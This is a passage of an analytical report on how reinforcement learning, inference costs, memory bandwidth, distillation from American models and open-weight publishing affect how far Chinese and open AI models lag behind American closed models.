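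## Whether reinforcement learning and inference make compute a larger advantage

The lag formula treats all compute alike, but developers now use much of it for reinforcement learning and inference, which place different demands on chips than pre-training does. Reinforcement learning has grown from a cheap last step into one of the largest costs of building a model, which probably makes the American advantage in training somewhat more valuable. But Chinese developers are less far behind in memory bandwidth, which inference depends on, and people outside China can run open models on their own chips.

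### Why most of the cost is inference

A reinforcement-learning run repeats the same loop thousands of times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup for mathematics. Before each update to its weights, the model tried 48 problems 16 times each. Correct solutions scored 1 and wrong ones −1, and the software compared each score with the average for the same problem. If four of the 16 attempts succeeded, the average was −0.5, so each success was 1.5 above it and each failure 0.5 below. The update then raised the likelihood of each success more strongly than it lowered the likelihood of each failure. If all 16 attempts got the same score, the model learned nothing from them.

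Each attempt could be about 14,000 tokens long, so the model might write nearly 11 million tokens for a single update. A typical run used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips. Of these, 64 generated attempts and 16 updated the weights, so inference took up four-fifths of the chip time.

Generating a token takes only about a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, but chips do it much less efficiently. A model has to write its answer one token at a time, whereas a training update can process a whole finished attempt at once. In *Ban the H20*, a ChinaTalk article from early 2025, Somala estimates that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens and 30% to 50% in training.

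The model also learns little from each attempt. Pre-training corrects the model's predictions at every token of text, but reinforcement learning may give only one score for thousands of tokens. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

### How the budgets have grown

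DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning used very little compute. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, report that training R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, took 100,000 hours of H800 time, 3.75% as much as pre-training. That is about $200,000 at $2 an hour, the rent DeepSeek assumes in its estimates. The cluster that trained V3 could have done the work in two days. The $200,000 does not cover failed experiments, the base model or the further training that produced R1.

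By December 2025 DeepSeek was spending more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The company wrote that open models did worse on hard tasks because their developers put too little compute into post-training, and that closed models appeared to be pulling ahead. DeepSeek was introducing its own remedy, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

American developers have published less. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, but it gave no absolute amounts. Ord illustrates the increase with a rise from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pre-training.

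If half of Luong's figure for Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning, xAI used about 2.5 × 10^26 operations for that stage. That would be 25 times Cunningham's estimate for all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but were probably close.

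This growth matters because developers with few chips could match the leaders' reinforcement learning only while it took little compute. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and uses 100 units for pre-training and one for reinforcement learning. The follower uses ten units for pre-training and can match the leader's reinforcement learning with one more. If the leader then raises its reinforcement learning to 100 units, the follower would need ten times the compute it used for pre-training to match it. The shortage used to affect mainly pre-training, but now it affects reinforcement learning too.

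This rapid growth could not last, however. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* points out that the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small share of all training compute. Once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total, which the article says is growing fourfold a year.

Longer tasks require more compute per attempt. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on an attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model needed 4.4 times as much compute to make half of its eventual improvement, though it ended up with a higher score. An agent that works on a program for hours might write a million tokens. Sixteen attempts at one such task would produce 16 million tokens, more than all 768 attempts used for each update in the main experiments.

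Developers are nevertheless moving towards such tasks. In August 2026 Meta said it had significantly increased training compute on coding tasks for Muse Spark 1.2. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Willison (2026) took the release as more evidence that long sequences of tool use are now the most important thing a model does.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues, many of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of GB200 time to study how results improve with compute. That was four times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, on faster chips. They compared training methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, fitted a curve to the first half of a run and checked whether it predicted the second half. Their longest run took 100,000 hours, and the curve from the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. The curve is:

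R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after C hours of training. R₀ is its starting score and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the hours of training it needs to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For the team's main recipe, M was 2,542 hours, B was 1.92 and the ceiling was 61%, so the model could not score higher however much it trained. If we assume the model starts at 30%, it reaches 40% after about 1,700 hours and 50% after about 3,500, so the second ten points take about as many hours as the first. Reaching 60% takes about 14,900 hours, so the third ten points take about 11,500, more than six times as many as the second.

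A developer with more chips can choose a recipe with a higher ceiling. The longest run used larger batches of attempts, which made the model learn more slowly but raised the ceiling to 64.5%. The table compares developers with 8,000 and 80,000 hours, using the two fitted curves and the same assumed starting point.

| Recipe | Score after 8,000 hours | Score after 80,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | 58% | 61% |
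| Larger batches | 43% | 63% |

If each developer picks the better recipe for its budget, ten times as much compute adds five or six points. The smaller developer would do much worse by copying the larger one's recipe. The result for smaller batches after 80,000 hours is less certain than the others because it is extrapolated from a much shorter run.

Better methods can matter as much as ten times the compute. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. The team published this change and its code for fitting learning curves, so any developer can use them. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes predicting the learning curve as a simple idea that had been hard to copy.

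The curves apply to one model and one set of tasks, and a stronger model changes them. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A laboratory that has reached a plateau can therefore switch to a bigger model or new tasks, but either one requires more compute.

Ord is more pessimistic about the returns to reinforcement learning. In two charts that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

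If Ord is right, a tenfold advantage in reinforcement learning adds about 15 points on such a test. A follower could get the same gain by letting its model write about three times as many tokens, but it would have to pay for them every time someone used the model. The leader's next step would also be expensive, because once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the whole training budget by 5.5. Ord concluded that one or two more jumps might be possible before cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

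Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI's charts contain too few data points to support strong conclusions, and that better methods have probably made reinforcement learning more productive since o1 and o3. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the best recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, the method behind R1.

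Results from 2026 differ on whether returns to reinforcement learning compute flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics and once on a mixture of mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates and then nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run kept improving steadily, but the mixed run began to level off.

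Cheng and colleagues also found that training a model in mathematics sometimes made it worse at other tasks. A developer that wants a generally capable model may therefore have to run reinforcement learning in many fields.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found steady returns over a much wider range, but it studied agents in two video games, not language models. Small experiments predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 points to an agent's rating, which is similar to a chess player's. On the usual scale for such ratings, the agent with ten times the compute would get the better score about four times in five. The Google DeepMind researchers doubt that such regular patterns exist in every environment.

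Pre-training also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games and then on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training started reinforcement learning at a higher level and gained more from each increase in it. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. They found the same link between longer pre-training and faster improvement in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

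Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a related result in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 versions of existing models. The best scores that developers reached after post-training rose with pre-training compute but eventually levelled off.

If the pattern that Shen and colleagues found in chess and language models holds for larger models, a developer short of compute would start reinforcement learning with a weaker model and then gain less from each chip it used. But the largest models they studied had only a billion parameters, far fewer than the flagships of DeepSeek or OpenAI.

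### How cheaply the results spread

A lab does not have to repeat reinforcement learning for every model. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used their outputs to train one general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the general model was only slightly worse than the specialists and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

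The same approach works between models of different sizes, as DeepSeek showed when it adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It can also work between companies if one can get enough outputs from the other's model.

DeepSeek's smaller models have improved quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a score of 74.2% on a software-engineering test, up from 54.4% for V4 Flash a few months earlier and slightly above Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%). The model also beat V4 Pro, its much larger predecessor, at competitive programming. These are DeepSeek's own results on benchmarks it chose, and Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The results still suggest that a developer can reach high coding scores without the largest models.

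Reinforcement learning probably makes a compute advantage in training more valuable, but only moderately. Followers can no longer match the leaders' budgets for this stage, and their weaker base models may gain less from it. But published methods can help as much as a tenfold increase in chips, and developers can transfer the resulting skills to other models with little compute. By July 2025, xAI was apparently using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, yet open models were probably no further behind in 2026 than in 2025.

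### Why memory bandwidth narrows the advantage

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. At one byte per parameter, the 37 billion active parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up 37 gigabytes. Nvidia's H20, the chip it designed for China, can read 4.0 terabytes a second, enough to read those weights about 108 times. An H100 can read 3.4 terabytes a second, enough for about 92. V3 is too large for one chip, but splitting it across several would not change the comparison. The H20 is therefore slightly better at this task, although the H100 does several times as much arithmetic. Somala reports a similar difference in practice, with the H20 producing up to 20% more tokens a second.

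A chip serving many users at once can read the model's weights once for all of them, but it has to read each user's KV cache separately. Memory bandwidth therefore matters most for agents and long reasoning, which produce large caches. DeepSeek's compression of the cache helps older chips serve more users. On short tasks, it also reduces the time chips spend waiting for memory, so the faster arithmetic of newer chips is a larger advantage.

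American developers have about ten times as much processing throughput as Chinese developers but only about six times as much memory bandwidth, mainly because chips' throughput has grown faster than their bandwidth. According to Somala, throughput grows about threefold every two years and bandwidth about 1.6-fold. If the average Chinese chip is two years older than the average American one, each American chip has about three times the throughput and 1.6 times the bandwidth. American developers would then need only 3.3 times as many chips to have ten times the throughput, and those chips would give them 5.3 times the bandwidth. If the age difference were about 20 months, they would have about six times the bandwidth.

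American rules also contributed, because they limited the H20's processing power but not its memory. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

This makes reinforcement learning less of a problem for Chinese developers than the tenfold ratio suggests. The split between chips in Khatri's experiments implies that four-fifths of reinforcement learning's chip time depends on bandwidth and one-fifth on throughput. At that split, the American advantage in reinforcement learning is about 6.8 to 1. If a training budget is divided equally between reinforcement learning and pre-training, the overall advantage is about 8.4 to 1. At G = 12, replacing 10 with 8.4 in the lag formula shortens the lag by less than a month.

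Reinforcement learning may also suit the way China's chips are spread out. Somala cites an Alibaba researcher who said that many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were separate groups in different places. Such groups are poorly suited to pre-training, where all the chips have to exchange data constantly. They can more easily generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because they only need to receive new weights from time to time and send back text.

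The smaller disadvantage in bandwidth may not last. Chinese chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory, and for now Nvidia is not shipping H200s to China.

### What the shortage means for serving customers

Reasoning models have made serving customers much more expensive. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, its first reasoning model, with the version before it and found that most of the improvement came from generating roughly 30 times as many tokens. Training costs the same however many people use a model, but a company pays for these tokens with every request. With six times the bandwidth, American companies could serve six times as many people with the same amount of reasoning, or let their models reason for longer.

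In early 2025 Somala argued that Chinese efficiency could cancel out this advantage. By Somala's figures, o1 cost about 27 times as much to run as R1, so a country with a fifteenth of the hardware could still do nearly twice as much inference. But Rhodium Group reported that DeepSeek charged about 4% of what OpenAI did, which is close to the same ratio. Prices include profit margins, so DeepSeek's real advantage in efficiency was probably smaller. American companies could also adopt DeepSeek's published methods.

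The disadvantage at any given level of capability shrinks with time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a company with a sixth of the bandwidth could serve today's capabilities at the current American scale in about nine to 13 months. It might take longer in China, because part of the saving comes from newer chips that Chinese companies cannot easily buy.

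Losing customers could still slow the next model by reducing revenue and the feedback from working users that Lambert, in Interconnects, considers very valuable for training. American companies already spend far more on AI, but CNAS (2026) warns that they face shortages too, so they can't immediately buy more chips with that money.

### Open models run on other people's chips

A shortage of inference chips in China limits DeepSeek's own service, but users elsewhere can run V4 on chips they own or rent. At one byte per parameter, V4's weights would fill 17 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek stores most of the weights in 4 bits, so about nine chips would be enough, plus some extra memory for the KV cache. Most individuals can't own that many chips, but a company can easily rent them.

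Foreign users can also partly make up for the effects of China's shortage on the model itself by having it reason for longer. Ord estimates that writing three times as many tokens compensates for a tenfold shortfall in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has a setting that lets users pay for more reasoning to get more accurate answers. For a user with plenty of chips, an open model may therefore be closer to the frontier than a test with a fixed amount of reasoning suggests. Customers of closed models can pay for longer reasoning too, so the extra reasoning helps most with tasks that both models can eventually solve.

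People outside China can even continue training Chinese models. Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, applied reinforcement learning to a Chinese base model without needing any Chinese chips. If a well-funded company did the same with a flagship model and published the result, open models could improve while Chinese labs remained short of compute. But someone would still have to pre-train the next base model, and the best Chinese developers have so far done that themselves.

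DeepSeek benefits much less from this than its users do, because a company that runs V4 on its own chips does not have to pay DeepSeek or tell it which tasks the model failed. Open models would fall further behind only later, if the lost revenue and feedback made the next models weaker.

### Automated research

American developers could gain most from their compute if AI agents took over much of AI research. Agents need inference to think and write code, and their experiments need training compute. At current ratios, American developers could run about six times as many agents as Chinese developers and give those agents ten times as much compute for experiments. Foreign users' chips would not help Chinese developers much with this research, because a laboratory does it before it has a model to publish.

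Research would speed up by less than the increase in agents. The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, six times as many agents would make progress about 2.3 times as fast, before counting the extra experiments. Even that speed-up could lengthen the lag considerably if it lasted, because better models would do better research. Somala argues that a small initial advantage in inference could grow into a decisive one in this way.

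Nobody has yet shown how much large teams of agents gain from additional members. Ord describes two extremely capable swarms from OpenAI, one with 1,200 agents, and asks how their abilities grow as more agents join. Ord also studied the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI research, and found that they could produce an explosive increase in capability only under certain conditions. If agents duplicate each other's work or run out of good experiments, having six times as many could help little.

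Companies also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. An American company that uses most of its compute to serve customers may have less left for research than the national ratio implies, while a Chinese company with few customers could use most of its compute for research. DeepSeek comes close to this, though its stock of chips is small.

Compute could matter more for automated research than for training or serving models, but the evidence is much weaker. The effect of China's chip shortage also depends heavily on when automated research takes off. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when SMIC will still be catching up and Chinese chips will still be expensive to make. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if automated research takes off only in the 2030s.

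## Learning from the outputs of stronger American models

Chinese developers can save compute by training on answers from stronger American models, a practice called distillation. This probably helps explain why open models lag closed models by only a few months. No published study isolates its effect on the gap. The closest thing to a measurement is Epoch AI's tentative estimate that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it.

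### How copying replaces searching

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of those probabilities, so a developer learning from a competitor's closed model has to use its written answers. The developer collects questions, saves the stronger model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest.

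In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to a November 2026 Reuters report published by AsiaOne. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of compute like the method because they can reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

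Distillation is especially useful just before reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it tries a problem 16 times, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once, so nearly all the compute is wasted. If training on examples from a stronger model first raises its success rate to once in 10 attempts, that chance rises to 81%.

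The follower still has to do the reinforcement learning itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the model being trained has to make the attempts it learns from. Distilled examples may not be necessary at the start. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any. The developer considers distillation a cheap convenience and says Zyphra uses it too.

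### What transfers and what does not

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples. The scores below, which Epoch AI collected, are percentages.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
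| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model reached 95% of R1's score on the easier mathematics but only 69% on the science questions. Small models can store less knowledge, and OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to be worse at recalling facts. This limit matters less for Chinese flagships, which are much larger.

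The strongest model is not always the best teacher, and a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers of fully open models have struggled to learn from the strongest models and have often done better with a smaller one.

Copying can begin very soon after a new model is released. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. MiniMax would still have needed time to train on the model's answers, so some lag would have remained.

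A distilled model can be more capable than its teacher. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. Kevin Xu, the investor who forecast a wider gap in 2026, goes too far when he writes in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026) that this can never happen. But a follower that wants to overtake the leader still has to add something the leader's answers don't contain, such as better data or more reinforcement learning of its own.

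### The accusations

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In a June 10 letter to two senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign between April 22 and June 5 (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The token counts below apply Interconnects' rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to all four companies.

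| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Possible tokens | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

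For comparison, Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens of example answers in post-training. Interconnects concludes that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected enough data to improve a model meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's data would have had a negligible effect on V4. The small volume doesn't fully establish that the effect was negligible, because DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models. But some of DeepSeek's alleged exchanges were about grading and censorship rather than new skills.

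Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected against its own models, so the totals could be higher. It also competes with the companies it accuses. It said Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much each model improved.

After R1 came out, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of taking hidden reasoning from its models, and in February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was still extracting outputs for distillation. In April, a memo from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

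On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. "Billions" could be anywhere from DeepSeek's total in the table to Alibaba's, so the figure gives little idea of how much the companies gained.

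In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Its examples mostly involve older American models, such as GPT-4o, and smaller Chinese ones. They show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to flagship models such as Kimi K3.

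A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Reuters report includes no estimate from either side of how much distillation has contributed.

### The replies

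When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to the US official, the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used around the world, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the ministry's response in the state-run Global Times, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, and objected that the advisory contained no evidence.

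Distillation is common and not itself illegal. The three US agencies acknowledged that it is a legitimate and useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's models without its permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

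Some Americans also see a double standard. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony that Anthropic trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. American developers learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to post-train its model Inkling. This was legal because Kimi K2.5 is open.

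### How much of the small gap distillation explains

Epoch AI bases its estimate on three comparisons. First, Qwen models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given science score, and over a hundred times less to reach a given mathematics score. Second, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Third, OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

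These comparisons measure savings in compute, data and parameters, which are not interchangeable. Isolating distillation's share of the gap would require training the same flagship Chinese model twice, once with American outputs and once without. Only the developers know exactly what data they used, and none has published such an experiment.

The lag formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a several-fold saving could shorten the lag. With a compute ratio of ten and effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the formula predicts a lag of 11 months, seven more than Epoch measured. If distillation made followers three times as efficient, it would account for about five of those seven months and would be the main explanation. With Luong's ratio of 33 for single training runs, the predicted lag would exceed Epoch's measurement by 13 months, and distillation would still account for only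 about five of them, making it one factor among several. The US official and those who disagreed with that assessment could therefore be assuming similar savings from distillation but different compute ratios.

The saving may be less than threefold for a flagship model. Much of Epoch's evidence comes from small models learning from much larger ones, and distillation does little to reduce the compute needed to pre-train a large new model. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance. He also argues that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came out too late to have much effect on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Earlier Claude models could have helped both.

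### What a crackdown would do

If followers completely lost a threefold gain and found no substitute, a four-month lag would grow to about nine months under the formula, even if their chips stayed the same. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because they can look for other models and data to learn from.

After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Constantin reports that Moonshot has also turned to Meta's models. Unless competitors also tighten their safeguards, a crackdown by two companies mainly changes which models Chinese developers learn from. Developers can also keep using answers they have saved, and can learn from one another's open models without needing anyone's permission.

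Another substitute is work by human experts, which American laboratories buy in large quantities from specialised companies. Xu found no comparable industry in China when he visited in 2026, and one research team told him that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. But he expects such an industry to grow quickly if developers need it, since it requires little capital or advanced technology. He thinks the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, and the Zyphra developer agrees that it would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. Liang, however, told his investors that labelling data was too expensive.

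Xu expects a crackdown on distillation to hurt independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai most, because Alibaba and ByteDance can train on data from their other businesses. If so, it would set back open models more than Chinese AI as a whole, since the independents publish most of the strongest open weights. The difference between the two groups is less clear if Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba is true, but even then Alibaba may depend on distillation less than the independents do.

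A crackdown on distillation would also hurt some skills more than others. Lambert considers distillation most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. In coding and mathematics, Chinese developers already have strong models to learn from. A crackdown could lengthen the lag in new fields while barely changing an average over older tests.

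Early evidence of these effects comes from late 2026, but it doesn't separate them from the effects of chip restrictions. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports delays to flagship models at DeepSeek and Z.ai, and attributes them to both the safeguards and the new limits on chips. The two restrictions can reinforce each other, because a developer that can no longer learn from the outputs of American models needs more compute to find good solutions by trial and error.

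Washington has few tools designed to stop unauthorised distillation. Existing export controls do not cover it, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions. According to Interconnects, the government would find it almost impossible to stop distillation entirely, and restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

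### Hidden reasoning and private models

American companies can make their models' outputs less useful for training other models by hiding reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A final answer alone doesn't show another model how to reach it. Google stopped showing Gemini's full traces, probably for this reason, according to Interconnects. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the traces. Hiding Gemini's traces also deprived outside researchers of material they had used in early work on reasoning.

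Final answers are somewhat useful even without the reasoning traces. A developer can use them to check its own model's attempts, and can ask the stronger model to write new tasks or grade solutions. Anthropic says that the companies it accused wanted tasks for reinforcement learning as well as answers to copy. Hiding the traces would therefore make followers do more of the search themselves, but would not completely stop them from learning from stronger models.

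Keeping the strongest models private would restrict followers more, because they could then learn only from weaker ones. In the one recent example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and by September Anthropic's researchers considered Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comparable to it. But since June Anthropic had been selling Fable 5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the public version of Mythos. Z.ai could therefore have learned from an equally strong model for about three months, so the example does not show how quickly it would have caught up without one.

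A company that keeps a model private also gives up the revenue from selling it. It could compromise by offering the model only inside its own products, but according to Interconnects, no leading laboratory is likely to stop selling direct access to its models, because too many customers build on that access.

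## Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing their best weights

Chinese companies can also withhold the weights of their best models. If they did, open models would fall further behind closed ones even if China had all the chips it wanted. Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16, 2026 without releasing the weights. Most of its leading competitors still publish their best weights, though often a week or two after launch and sometimes under licences that require large users to pay.

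### What Chinese companies published in 2026

| Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Late April | Published |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16 | Published July 27, after 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | August 3 | Published August 12, after 9 days |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 14 | Published August 28, after 14 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 10 | Published at launch |
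| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 23 | Published November 4, after 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | November 16 | Closed |
| Doubao flagships (ByteDance) | Various | Closed |

According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai explained its delay by saying that GLM-5.3 had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. On one exploit-writing test, the model scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

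Moonshot published a model that is slightly worse at hacking than the best it can make. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The published model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the full data and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

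The licences also differ. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the model without paying DeepSeek. Moonshot requires large-scale users of Kimi K3 to buy a commercial licence. Z.ai's own licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before selling access to the model, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Alibaba planned to ask major users of Qwen3.8-Max for a share of their revenue, according to The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026). These terms don't stop anyone from downloading the weights, and they restrain only users who obey them.

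Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights three months after it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with Alibaba's earlier flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had published, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). Keeping Qwen4-Max closed was therefore a return to Alibaba's usual practice for the series. Alibaba said smaller Qwen4 models would follow soon, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026).

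Alibaba's decision has probably done little harm to open models so far. The company's own charts show Qwen4-Max narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, but the model scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below the 67.2 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. One company can stop publishing without much effect on the lag as long as a competitor of similar strength continues.

### Why scarce chips can favour publication

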